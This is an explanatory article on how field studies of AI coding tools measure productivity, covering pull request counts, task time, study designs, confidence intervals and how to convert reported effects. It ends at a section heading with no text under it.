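# Outcome metrics in field studies of AI coding tools and why their results diverge

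## What field studies of AI coding tools measure

AI coding tools are programs that write or change software for a developer. They run on large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and code, and they have spread quickly since GitHub opened its assistant Copilot to the public in June 2022. Employers want to know how much more their developers get done with these tools. Laboratory exercises measure this on small tasks that a researcher has written in advance, while field studies measure it on work that developers needed to do anyway for their own jobs or projects.

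Field studies of AI coding tools have found effects in opposite directions. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) pooled three company trials covering 4,867 developers and found that those who used an AI tool completed about 26% more tasks a week. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 16 experienced open-source developers run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI.

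"Task" means different things in the company trials and in METR's trial. In the company trials, a task is a pull request, a bundle of proposed code changes, and the researchers counted how many each developer finished in a week. In METR's trial, a task is an item from a list that the developer drew up beforehand, and the researchers compared the hours it took. A developer who starts a second job while an AI tool works on the first may well spend longer on each and still finish more in a week. The trials also differed in their developers, code, tools and design, so the difference in metrics can't be assumed to explain the whole gap.

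### The path of one change

A software project keeps its code in a repository, a shared collection of files with a history of every change. Becker and colleagues use a small, real example to explain how code gets into a repository. It comes from pandas, a popular library for the programming language Python. The pandas function for computing correlations could return values above 1, the maximum for a correlation. Someone reported the bug on the project's list of issues, which contains bugs to fix and features to build.

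Somebody then had to decide that this bug was worth fixing. The usual metrics don't measure this decision, although AI tools can change it. In a later METR trial, some developers said they now attempted different kinds of tasks, choosing ones the tools were good at (METR, 2026).

The developer then writes the code, working on a separate copy and saving progress in commits, each a small set of changes. Occasionally the developer also builds the program, turning the code into a form that runs, to check that it works. Studies of task time start timing at this stage, and some studies count commits and builds. Cui and colleagues counted both as secondary measures. They expected both counts to rise with the amount of work done, but acknowledged that neither a commit nor a build is a finished product.

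When the fix seems ready, the developer opens a pull request (PR), which submits the changes for review before they join the shared code. In code review, another contributor reads and tests the changes and may ask for more. The pandas PR forced the results to stay between −1 and 1, and its reviewer asked whether other functions needed a similar fix. Merge judgments measure whether reviewers consider the work good enough to accept. Researchers can use the decisions a project's reviewers have already made, or collect pieces of work and ask reviewers for new judgments. The task clock is still running during review. METR's trial counted the time developers spent on revisions after review but not the reviewers' hours, so code that is quick to write but slow to check can seem to have taken less work than it did.

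Most counts of finished work are based on merges, when pull requests (PRs) are accepted into the shared codebase. The usual measure is throughput, here merged PRs per developer per week, though the exact rule varies. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, counted a PR only if it merged within 28 days of its creation, which gives PRs from early and late weeks of the study the same amount of time to merge.

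Faults in the code come to light after it is merged and released to users. Suppose that forcing the correlations into range had only hidden a deeper error in pandas. Another developer would later revert (undo) or rewrite the change. The PR count would still be one, and the task time would stay the same. Only measures of code survival and defects, which are taken weeks or months after the merge, would reflect the repair.

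| Metric family | Where it takes its reading | Typical unit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of pull requests or commits | Commits during writing, pull requests at merge | Items per developer per week | The size and worth of each item |
| Task time | From the start of work to the author's last revision | Working hours per task | The reviewer's hours, and the choice of task |
| Merge judgments | Review | Accept or reject | The hours behind the work, and its later fate |
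| Code survival and defects | After the merge | Share of added lines still unmodified, reverts, bug fixes | Work that never merged, and the hours behind it |

A study can use several of these measures at once, and one measure can expose a flaw in another. Becker and colleagues object to pull request (PR) counts because AI may lead developers to split the same work into more PRs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tests for this at a company that set out to double its PRs. The median PR grew from 35 to 61 lines as the count rose, which is hard to reconcile with splitting.

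### Autocomplete tools and agents

AI tools assist at different points on the path from issue to pull request. An autocomplete tool helps only while the developer is writing code, by suggesting the next lines, which the developer accepts or ignores. The 2022 and 2023 version of Copilot, used in the three company trials, was an autocomplete tool. An agent takes an instruction in ordinary language, searches the repository, edits files, runs commands and tests, and tries again when something fails. It can carry a change through most of the path. Cursor, the code editor that most developers in METR's study used in early 2025, offered both autocomplete and an agent. Claude Code and Copilot CLI, the tools in the Microsoft rollout that Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied, are agents that developers run by typing instructions in a command-line window.

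The shift from autocomplete to agents has made task time and output counts harder to use as metrics. A developer using autocomplete works on one task until it is done, so the hours are easy to assign. In METR's later trial, some developers found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something unrelated while the agent ran. Output counts are harder to interpret because one person with a group of agents can now produce an enormous number of pull requests.

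### What developers report, and the SPACE framework

Self-reports are a fifth source of evidence. They have no fixed place on the path because a survey can ask about a single task or a whole year. They are also a very weak measure of speed. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers estimated afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, but their recorded hours had gone up.

Developers also self-reported the hours each task took, which the researchers could partly check against screen recordings. But the hours spent on a task just finished are much easier to get right than an estimate of how long it would have taken without AI.

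*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a review of 45 papers on AI coding assistants, found the same pattern. Of the productivity results based on developers' perceptions, 71% were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures. The comparison is exploratory because one paper could contribute several results. Some of the difference may come from how the survey questions are worded. A developer who disagrees with the statement that AI improved their productivity could mean either that nothing changed or that things got worse.

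Surveys are still useful, because a repository's records are a poor guide to whether people are exhausted or can work without interruption. *The SPACE of Developer Productivity*, published in 2021 by Nicole Forsgren, Margaret-Anne Storey and four colleagues, makes this point as part of the standard argument that no single number captures how productive a developer is. Its framework has five dimensions: satisfaction and well-being, performance (what the work achieves), activity (counts of actions or outputs), communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. It recommends measuring at least three. Adding pull requests to a dashboard that already has commits does not add a dimension, because both measure activity. When the six authors met for a panel five years later, Jenna Butler said that counts of lines and pull requests were coming back with AI, according to Engineering Enablement's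 *Five years later*, an account by another of the six. Butler is also one of three co-authors on the Microsoft rollout study, which measures output by merged PRs while acknowledging that a merged PR is not the same as the value it delivers. Researchers often use such counts despite knowing the objection, because the data are available for every developer in the company.

Wittig and colleagues found 187 different measures in their 45 papers. The typical paper that set out to study productivity used five.

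### Three study designs

To measure the effect of an AI tool, a study has to compare the work done with the tool to an estimate of what would have happened without it. Studies commonly make this estimate in one of three ways.

The company trials gave a randomly chosen group of developers access to the tool and temporarily withheld it from the rest. (At the third company, everyone got access within weeks, in random order.) Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference in output is evidence of the tool's effect. But many people don't take up the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the chosen group signed up in the first two weeks, and it took two reminder emails to raise the figure to 42.5%.

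There are therefore two effects to report. The offer effect (statisticians say "intention to treat") is the average over everyone who was offered the tool, including those who never opened it. The user effect is the effect on those who used the tool because of the offer. The simplest way to get from one to the other is a division:

user effect = offer effect ÷ difference in the share of users between the two groups

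Suppose an offer raises average output by 10%, and 42.5% of the offered group use the tool, against 0.5% of the others. If the offer doesn't change the output of people who ignore it, the users must have gained about 10 ÷ 0.42, or 24%. The 26% in Cui and colleagues is a user effect, from a more elaborate calculation of this kind that gives extra weight to the periods when the two groups' use differed most. A manager who plans to buy licences and let people decide whether to use them should expect a smaller average gain. The user effect also applies only to people whom an email could persuade to use the tool, and others might gain more or less.

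METR's trial randomly assigned individual tasks to be done with or without AI. Each developer listed real issues and forecast how long each would take before a simulated coin flip determined whether AI was allowed on it. Because every developer worked under both conditions, differences in speed between developers could not bias the comparison, and 16 people were enough for a usable estimate. But the method depends on developers submitting their tasks honestly. In the later trial, 30% to 50% of developers told METR that they held some tasks back because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. This creates a selection effect, since the tasks in the study differ from those left out. METR notes that assigning each developer to a single condition would reduce this problem, but it would also make people more reluctant to join and give the study less power to detect an effect.

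**Observation of adopters over time.** Researchers often have no randomised experiment, only records of people who chose to adopt a tool. Comparing adopters with everyone else is risky because keen developers may already have been more productive. Difference-in-differences instead compares how much each group changed. Suppose adopters go from 2.0 to 2.6 merged PRs a week, while non-adopters go from 2.0 to 2.2. The estimated effect is the adopters' rise of 0.6 minus the non-adopters' rise of 0.2, which is 0.4 PRs a week, or 20% of the adopters' starting rate. This calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. If people adopt the tool just as a busy project begins, the estimate wrongly includes the project's extra output in the tool's effect.

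Cui and colleagues estimated the change in pull requests at the same three companies using both random assignment and difference-in-differences, an observational method. The pooled increase was 26% with random assignment and 6% with difference-in-differences. At Accenture, the consultancy among the three, difference-in-differences gave the higher estimate, 53% against 18%. The experimental figures are imprecise, so some of the disagreement is noise, but evidently no simple correction would turn an observational estimate into an experimental one.

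Murphy-Hill and colleagues used a related method. They studied Microsoft engineers who were using command-line agents in the second week of January 2026, and used the output of non-users to predict how many PRs these engineers would have merged without the agents. The engineers merged 24% more than predicted. As a check, the researchers reran the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found a difference of −1.1%, close to the expected zero. This suggests the predictions were sound for the months before the rollout, but it cannot rule out a later event that affected only the adopters, such as a product launch.

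### Reading a confidence interval

Every estimate above would have differed somewhat with other developers or other weeks. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect.

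For the company trials, the estimate is 26.08% with a standard error of 10.3, which gives an interval from roughly 6% to 46%. The interval is wide for nearly five thousand developers because the number of pull requests a developer completes varies widely from week to week. Before the trial, Microsoft's control group averaged 0.86 a week with a standard deviation of 1.49, and in most weeks a developer completed none. The *Management Science* version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* keeps the 26% estimate and adds to its abstract that results vary across the experiments.

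METR's 19% estimate has an interval from 2% to 39%. The interval extends slightly further above the estimate than below it because Becker and colleagues calculated it on the logarithm of task time and then converted it back. Both intervals exclude zero, so chance alone is a poor explanation for either result, but both also include effects much smaller than the headline estimates.

Among the new recruits in METR's later trial, tasks took an estimated 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Although the interval includes zero, it does not prove that AI had no effect, because the data fit a useful speedup and a modest slowdown about equally well.

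A confidence interval accounts for chance variation among the people and tasks in a study, but not for bias. If the study is missing the tasks where AI would help most, a larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong number. METR thinks its later trial missed such tasks, and that the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates.

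## Putting reported effects on one scale

A 50% cut in time per task is equivalent to a 100% rise in output, because the developer can finish twice as many tasks in the same hours. Time can't fall by more than 100%, while output has no upper limit, so large gains look smaller when a study reports them as time. The rate ratio puts both kinds of result on one scale. It is output per hour with AI divided by output per hour without it, so a value above 1 is a speedup and a value below 1 is a slowdown.

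### Changes in time and changes in output

Suppose task time changes by a fraction c, which is negative when tasks take less time. Then

rate ratio = 1 ÷ (1 + c)

In a 2023 laboratory experiment by Sida Peng and colleagues, developers wrote a basic web server in JavaScript, a task that Becker and colleagues consider unrepresentative of most software work. Developers with Copilot took 55.8% less time, so their output per hour was 1 ÷ 0.442 = 2.26 times that of developers without it. A 2024 company trial by Elise Paradis and colleagues, also on an artificial task, found a 21% reduction in task time, a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.79 = 1.27. Task time rose 19% in METR's first trial, a ratio of 1 ÷ 1.19 = 0.84, so output per hour fell by 16%, not 19%. For the developers who returned for METR's later trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time, a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.82 = 1.22.

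People often report a percentage reduction in time as an equal percentage increase in productivity. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) describes the 55.8% reduction in completion time from Peng's experiment as a 55.8% productivity increase. If productivity means output per hour, the increase was 126%. The word "faster" is also ambiguous, since "56% faster" could mean 56% less time or 1.56 times the speed. Becker and colleagues concede in a footnote that "speedup" and "slowdown" properly refer to rates, but they use the terms for changes in time.

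Going from output to time uses the same formula in reverse. If output rises by 26%, each unit takes 1 ÷ 1.26 = 0.79 of the time it took before, or about 21% less. The 26% from the three company trials and the 21% from Paradis's trial therefore look like the same result in different units. But this holds only if developers work the same hours as before and a PR contains the same amount of work. Otherwise

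rate ratio = (ratio of PR counts × ratio of PR sizes) ÷ ratio of hours

If developers merge 26% more PRs, but each PR contains 10% less work and the developers work 10% longer, the rate ratio is 1.26 × 0.9 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.03. They complete only about 3% more work per hour.

Studies that count PRs rarely have the figures needed for this correction. At the company that set out to double its PRs, the count per active developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. Developers were also active on more days, 15.2 a month compared with 14.1, and the typical PR had more lines. Adjusting for the extra days would give a rate ratio below 2.09, and adjusting for the larger PRs would raise it if more lines mean more work. But active days don't measure hours worked, and lines are a poor measure of work, so there is no sound way to convert 2.09 into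 a change in time per unit.

Converting task time into weekly output also assumes that developers do one task at a time. Suppose a developer instead works on two tasks at once, and each takes 1.19 hours rather than 1 hour. The developer finishes two tasks in 1.19 hours, so output per hour is 1.68 times what it was, but a study that timed each task would report a 19% slowdown.

### Averages that disagree

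A study of many tasks has to combine their results into one number, and it can do this in several ways. Suppose AI lengthens a one-hour task to two hours and shortens a ten-hour task to six. The time ratios are 2 and 0.6, and their average is 1.3, or 30% longer. Their geometric mean, the square root of 2 × 0.6, is about 1.1, or 10% longer. Total time, however, falls from 11 hours to 8, a drop of 27%. The three methods agree only when AI changes the time for every task by the same proportion.

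Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recommends comparing total or average times, because that is what a manager means by hours saved. METR used a regression on the logarithm of time, which estimates the geometric mean. Lijo reanalysed METR's public data and found a slowdown of 24% in average time (a rate ratio of 0.81), against METR's 19% (0.84). Both figures adjust for the slightly harder tasks that chance put in the AI group. Dividing the raw average times, without that adjustment, gives 34% (0.75). The choice of average doesn't change the direction of METR's result, but it changes the estimate by more than the entire effect found in some studies.

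### Log points

Researchers often analyse the natural logarithm of time or output, so that an increase from 2 PRs to 3 counts the same as one from 20 to 30. The resulting coefficients are in log points, and a coefficient of b means the outcome is multiplied by e^b, where e is about 2.718. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* includes an estimate that adopting AI raised a developer's monthly PRs by 0.354 log points, which is an increase of about 42% (e^0.354 is 1.42), not 35%. Log points and percentages are close for small coefficients (0.05 log points is 5.1%), but the difference grows quickly as coefficients get larger (0.54 log points is 72%).

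Log points are convenient because they are symmetric and can be added. Doubling is +0.69 and halving is −0.69, so we can convert a change in time to a change in rate by flipping the sign. METR's 19% increase in time is +0.174 log points of time, hence −0.174 of rate, and e^−0.174 is 0.84, as before. The same company's 0.54 is the sum of 0.14 at adoption, 0.45 from accumulated use and the remaining −0.05 for the company-wide mandate. In percentages, these are gains of 15% and 57% and a loss of 5%, which sum to 67% rather than the actual 72% because percentage changes multiply.

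Each end of a confidence interval converts separately. METR's interval of 2% to 39% more time becomes a rate ratio interval of 0.72 to 0.98, with the ends in reverse order because more time means a lower rate.

### Plus and minus signs

In its February 2026 update, METR estimated "a speedup of -18%" for the returning developers, meaning that tasks took 18% less time with AI. The minus sign refers to the change in time, but a negative speedup normally means a slowdown, so a reader could wrongly conclude that AI slowed these developers down. The preceding sentence in the update avoids this problem by stating that tasks took 19% longer in the first trial.

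One participant in that first trial used the opposite convention. In a discussion of *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, the participant gave a personal "speed up" of between −200% and 40% and described the range as mostly negative, meaning slower. This can't be METR's convention, because no task can take 200% less time. The range must run from 200% more time to 40% less, which is a rate ratio of 0.33 to 1.67.

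Other readers correctly reported a speedup but understated its size. *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) describes posts that presented the update as proof of an 18% productivity boost. The 18% was a reduction in time, which is equivalent to a 22% gain in output per hour. The source's main objection to these posts is that METR considered the data too compromised for a reliable estimate. The interval, from 38% less time to 9% more, also includes no effect.

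### From coding time to the working week

A tool that speeds up coding leaves meetings as long as they were. Suppose coding takes up a share f of the time behind each unit of output, and AI changes coding time by a fraction c. Then

change in total time = f × c

output ratio = 1 ÷ (1 + f × c)

If coding takes up 40% of working time and a tool cuts coding time by 30%, total time falls by 12% and output can rise by about 14% (1 ÷ 0.88 − 1). Even if coding took no time, the other 60% would remain, so output could rise by at most 67%. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, which was originally about the speed of computers. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example in which a tool makes one-fifth of the work 20 times as fast, but the whole job becomes only 1.235 times as fast.

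The formula assumes that the rest of the work takes as long per unit of output as before. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found otherwise in data from 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so the coding gains did not fully carry over to the firms' output. Suppose review took 10% of the week in the example above and now takes 50% longer per unit. That adds 5% to total time, so the time saved falls from 12% to 7% and output rises by about 8% instead of 14%.

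It also assumes that the steps happen one after another and that developers can spend the hours they save on more of the same mix of work. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that finishing code sooner may save no time overall if the code then waits for a scheduled review.

The result depends heavily on the share of time spent coding, and published figures for it vary widely. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 and found that coding took about 11% of their week, slightly less than meetings. Only 8% of those invited completed the survey, and it coincided with a company push on security work. A newer but much smaller study, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), asked 21 developers at SAP to estimate how they usually divide their week. They put writing code at 29%, meetings at 17%, debugging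 at 14% and running tests at 10%.

Much of the variation in estimates of the share of working time spent coding comes from how studies define coding. Kumar and colleagues listed sixteen activities, with separate entries for debugging, refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and writing tests. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) puts the share at 11–16% in surveys with such detailed lists, but at over 60% when coding includes debugging and refactoring. If coding time falls by 30%, output rises by 3% when coding takes 11% of working time, by about 10% when it takes 29%, and by 22% when it takes 60%.

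The share of the week used should cover the same activities that the study timed. METR timed developers as they read code, tested, debugged and revised their work after review, so the 11% share is far too narrow for its results. At SAP, writing code, debugging and running tests together took 53% of the week. With that share, the 18% time saving in METR's later trial would mean about 11% more output over a whole week, compared with 22% on the timed tasks.

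The formula requires the share of time developers spend coding without AI, but the SAP developers were already using AI. If AI had cut their coding time by 30% without changing the time they spent on other work, the 29% share they reported for coding would correspond to about 37% without AI.

### The headline results compared

The table uses the studies' own headline figures without scaling them to a whole week. A rate ratio from a timing study applies to the tasks in that study. For studies that count PRs, the table gives the ratio of PR counts and marks the conversion as not legitimate, because those studies did not fix hours or the amount of work in a PR.

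| Study | Effect in original units | Rate ratio | Is the conversion legitimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, laboratory task | 55.8% less time | 2.26 | Yes |
| Paradis and colleagues, company trial on an artificial task | 21% less time | 1.27 | Yes |
| Becker and colleagues, METR's early-2025 trial | 19% more time | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) | Yes |
| METR, later trial, returning developers | 18% less time | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) | Doubtful: time records are unreliable for developers running several agents at once |
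| METR, later trial, new recruits | 4% less time | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Cui and colleagues, three company trials | 26% more PRs per week | None; PR count ratio 1.26 | No |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues, Microsoft rollout | 24% more merged PRs than predicted | None; PR count ratio 1.24 | No |
| *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, effect of adoption | +0.354 log points of monthly PRs | None; PR count ratio 1.42 | No |

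## Counting pull requests and commits in company rollouts

A company's version control system records every pull request (PR) and commit with its author and date. A company that gives its developers an AI tool can therefore compare the output of thousands of people before and after, without timing tasks or running surveys.

Cui and colleagues argue that the scope of a PR stays fairly stable within an organisation, because developers there share habits about how much to put in one. Scope varies a lot between organisations. Before the three company trials of Copilot, control-group developers completed 0.86 PRs a week at Microsoft and 0.13 at Accenture, where a PR changes a client's live code and must pass several rounds of review. An extra 0.1 PRs a week would be a 12% gain at Microsoft and a 77% gain at Accenture. The researchers therefore report effects as percentages of each company's own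 starting rate.

### From a log to a number

Researchers have to decide which PRs to count and which week to assign them to. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026), a study of Microsoft engineers during 2025, uses the same 28-day merge window as Microsoft's 2026 rollout study. It assigns each PR to the week its author created it, not the week it merged. If an engineer writes a fix with Copilot and then goes on holiday, and a reviewer approves it a week later, dating the PR by its merge would credit the work to a week without any AI use. Creation dates reduce this problem, though work on a large PR may have begun well before the engineer opened it. The merge window can also undercount AI-written code, because more of it will miss the cutoff if it waits longer for review.

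In the trial data, developers completed at least one PR in only 37% of weeks at Microsoft, 34% at the anonymous company and 13% at Accenture. Some of the weeks without a PR are holidays, which add noise. Heilman and colleagues removed weeks with less than 10 hours of activity on the engineer's computer but kept working weeks with no coding. Removing every week without a PR would be a mistake, because a useful tool may turn some of those weeks into productive ones. If a developer used to finish one PR in four weeks out of ten and now does so in five out of ten, output has risen 25%, but the average for weeks with a PR is still one.

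Extreme values are the other problem. The highest count for one developer in one week was 892 at Microsoft and 876 at the anonymous company, presumably the work of automated scripts. A single week like that adds as much to Microsoft's total as about a thousand average weeks. Researchers can cap such values at a cutoff (winsorising) or drop them (trimming). Murphy-Hill and colleagues dropped engineers whose earlier PR output fell below the 5th percentile or above the 95th, and required at least two merged PRs in a four-week period before the rollout. Because both rules use earlier output, the new tools can't have affected who stayed in the sample. But the result describes engineers who were already merging code regularly, so it doesn't necessarily apply to a company's whole technical staff.

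### The three trials of autocomplete

The trials in Cui and colleagues are the best evidence on PR counts because they randomized who got Copilot first. The trials differed in almost everything else. Microsoft began with an email invitation in September 2022 and ended its trial early, in April 2023, when the control group started asking for access. Accenture ran a five-month trial in Southeast Asia in 2023, offered online training and asked managers to encourage use. An anonymous electronics manufacturer invited everyone within about six weeks.

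| Company | Developers analysed | User effect on PRs (standard error) | 95% interval | Weight in pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | +27.4% (12.9) | 2% to 53% | 64% |
| Accenture | 316 | +17.9% (18.7) | −19% to 55% | 30% |
| Anonymous company | 3,030 | +54.0% (42.6) | −30% to 138% | 6% |
| Pooled | 4,867 | +26.1% (10.3) | 6% to 46% | 100% |

The pooled figure is an average of the companies' estimates, weighted by 1 ÷ (standard error)². The anonymous company supplied 62% of the developers but has only 6% of the weight, because its groups differed in access only briefly. The pooled figure therefore mostly reflects the Microsoft result. With standard errors this large, chance alone would usually spread the three estimates further apart than they are.

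The pooled estimate also depends on the extra weight that Cui and colleagues gave to periods when the groups' use of Copilot differed most. Without this weighting, Microsoft's estimate falls from 27% to 11%, and the pooled estimate falls to 19% with an interval from −11% to 48%. The weighting is sensible because the other periods contain little information. But the companies had run the trials for their own purposes, and nobody had registered an analysis plan in advance. For readers who distrust choices made after the data came in, the evidence for a gain is weaker than the headline interval suggests.

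Accenture began an earlier trial in April 2023 but abandoned it when layoffs removed 42% of the participants. For the 204 who remained, the estimated effect on PRs was −39%, with a standard error of 37. Records of who used Copilot were incomplete, so the researchers left this trial out of their main result. Including it lowers the pooled gain to 21%, with an interval from 2% to 41%.

All of these are effects of using the tool, and the effect of being offered it was much smaller. In the weeks before the control groups got access, offering developers Copilot raised PRs by an estimated 4.7% across Microsoft and Accenture, with an interval from about −2% to 12%. Few developers had adopted it by then, and Cui and colleagues warn against using those early adoption rates to forecast what would happen later at a company.

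Commits rose by 14% and builds by 38% at Microsoft and Accenture, the only companies where the researchers could count them. The confidence interval for commits includes zero. The number of builds is a poor measure of output. At Accenture, builds rose 92% and commits hardly changed, while the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%. Developers may have been accepting Copilot's suggestions and then building the program to find out whether they worked, so the extra builds could even be a sign of wasted effort.

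The PR counts at Microsoft came with no visible fall in quality. The share of reviewers who approved a PR rose by about 10%, and other measures, such as the number of review comments, were too noisy to interpret. Developers newer to the company gained more than longer-serving colleagues (39% against 13%), though this difference could also be due to chance.

### Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

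By January 2026, Microsoft's engineers had had Copilot in their code editors for years, including its agent mode. The 24% increase that Murphy-Hill and colleagues found for command-line agents is therefore relative to colleagues who already had AI tools, while the 26% increase in the earlier trials was relative to developers who mostly had none. Because the comparisons differ, the similar percentages are no reason to treat the two findings as the same result.

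To predict the adopters' output without the agents, the researchers took a sample of engineers who created PRs but never used either agent, split it at random into ten groups, and calculated each group's average number of merged PRs per day. They then used a statistical model and 461 days of data from before the rollout to find the combination of these ten series that best tracked the adopters' output. They extended that combination through the 115 days after the rollout to create a synthetic comparison group. The adopters' output was 24.0% higher than this group's, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

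The placebo test's estimate was close to zero, but its interval ran from −10.6% to 8.6%. The test could therefore have missed a bias of several percentage points, though probably not one large enough to produce the whole 24%.

The placebo test couldn't detect another possible source of error. If engineers without agents spent more time reviewing their colleagues' extra PRs and less time writing their own code, output in the comparison group would fall and the adopters' gain would look too large.

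The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, but the intervals overlap, so it did not clearly fade. Murphy-Hill and colleagues contrast this with the open-source projects studied in *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025), where output rose after the projects adopted Cursor but the increase disappeared within about three months.

The researchers also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15% more PRs in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more in weeks with five or more days of use. A week with many small, well-defined jobs gives an engineer more chances to use an agent and also produces more PRs, so a company that got everyone to use agents daily might not gain 50%. Murphy-Hill and colleagues say that heavy-use weeks may contain lighter tasks, and they treat the pattern as an association.

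Comparing the two tools raises the same difficulty. Among engineers who used only one of them, merged PRs were 25% higher in weeks with Copilot CLI and 11% higher in weeks with Claude Code. This surprised the researchers, since public comparisons at the time tended to favour Claude Code. They suggest that engineers may have used the tools for different kinds of work, that Copilot CLI may have been better adapted to how Microsoft works, or both. If engineers used Claude Code for larger jobs, its measured increase in PRs would be smaller for that reason alone.

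All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot CLI. They acknowledge that this may have shaped their questions, design and interpretation. Microsoft's interest is most direct in the comparison between tools. The researchers also note that the study covers one company, counts only PRs on Azure DevOps (Microsoft's platform for managing software projects) and may miss drawbacks such as more complicated code.

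### The same engineer in different weeks

Heilman and colleagues tried to separate the effect of AI from the effect of simply working more. They used 43 weeks of data from 2025 on 16,223 engineers in Microsoft's Cloud+AI organisation, and measured how often each engineer interacted with Copilot in a code editor. Microsoft also logs how long engineers are active in code editors and web browsers. The researchers fitted a model of this form:

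log of expected PRs = engineer's usual level + week's level + 0.021 × coding hours + 0.031 × browser hours + effect of Copilot use

The first term compares engineers only with themselves, so a talented engineer who likes Copilot doesn't bias the result. The second removes anything that affected everyone in a given week. The next two adjust for effort. An engineer who codes for ten more hours than usual should complete about 23% more PRs (e^0.21 is 1.23) whether or not Copilot helps. The researchers considered dividing PRs by coding hours instead, but in their data doubling the hours did not double the PRs.

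Weeks of high Copilot use had 40.5% more completed PRs than weeks without Copilot (the coefficient is 0.340, and e^0.340 is 1.405). The 95% interval is narrow, about 37% to 44%, because the data cover more than 400,000 working weeks. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, so the main uncertainty is whether the weeks differed in ways that the logs don't record.

Moderate Copilot use was associated with 39% more PRs, almost as many as high use, and low use with 21% more. Low use meant 1 to 41 interactions in a week, counting every suggestion Copilot displayed. It is hard to see how so little help could raise a week's output by a fifth. Some of the difference may instead reflect whether engineers spent the week writing new code or investigating a fault or reading someone else's work. Heilman and colleagues interpret the flattening at high use as diminishing returns, which is also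 possible.

The researchers ran seven checks on rival explanations. If engineers were more energetic or more interested in AI in some weeks, their use of Copilot in Word, Excel and Teams should also predict PRs, but it was associated with differences of only around 3% at most. If a team's deadline raised both Copilot use and output, an engineer's use should predict teammates' PRs, but those rose by only 1% to 2%. Engineers also did more code reviews in high-use weeks, so they weren't producing more PRs by neglecting review. Copilot use in the previous or following week added nothing to the prediction, which makes productive spells lasting several weeks a less likely explanation. Together, these results make a shared deadline or a general burst of enthusiasm unlikely as the main cause. However, the checks can't detect whether an individual engineer had easier coding to do in a given week.

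Heilman and colleagues call their estimate conservative because adjusting for coding hours leaves out some of the time that Copilot saves. The estimate is conservative for output per coding hour, but not for the number of PRs. If Copilot lets an engineer finish the usual two PRs in eight hours of coding instead of ten, and the engineer spends the other two hours in design meetings, output per coding hour rises 25% while weekly PRs stay the same. The model predicts about 4% fewer PRs for a week with two fewer coding hours, so the estimated gain from Copilot would be about 4%, far below the gain per hour but above the zero gain in PRs. The 40.5% therefore can't be used as a rate ratio, even though it adjusts for hours.

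### Agents at Cursor's customers

In 2025 Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied what happened when Cursor made its agent the default mode in its code editor. *The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025), a summary on Cursor's own website, reports that organisations already using Cursor merged 39% more pull requests (PRs) relative to the trend at organisations that didn't use it. The share of PRs that developers later reverted did not change significantly, and the share that fixed bugs fell slightly.

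Cursor's 39% figure comes from comparing 24 organisations that had Cursor with eight that did not, according to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025). Cursor's summary mentions tens of thousands of users, which makes the figure sound better supported than it is. With only eight organisations in the comparison group, a hiring freeze or a big release at one or two of them could noticeably change the result. Organisations that had bought Cursor early may also have been growing faster. The study is useful evidence that PR counts rise with agents outside Microsoft, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

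### When commits do not move

Some studies of commits have found no effect. In *Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot*, Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues (2025) followed 25 Copilot users and 14 non-users over two years at NAV IT, the technology department of Norway's labour and welfare agency. They counted 26,317 commits, excluding those that only merge one line of work into another. The users felt more productive, but their commit counts showed no statistically significant change after they adopted Copilot. They had been more active than the non-users before adopting it, so comparing the two groups only after adoption would have made an existing difference look like an effect of Copilot.

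The null result is weak evidence against an effect. With 39 people, Stray and colleagues would probably have missed a gain as large as the 18% increase in commits estimated in Microsoft's trial, which wasn't statistically significant even with about 1,500 developers. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a null result for merged PRs, from a randomised workplace trial led by their co-author Jenna Butler.

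In a much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched AI users among more than 100,000 GitHub developers with similar developers who had not adopted the tools. They estimate that commits rose by 40% when developers used autocomplete, by 140% when they also had interactive agents, and by 180% when they added agents that work on their own. With all three, the number of projects rose by only 50%. A company that reports commits will therefore tend to report a larger gain than one that counts something closer to a finished product.

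### Splitting, longer code, easier tasks and longer hours

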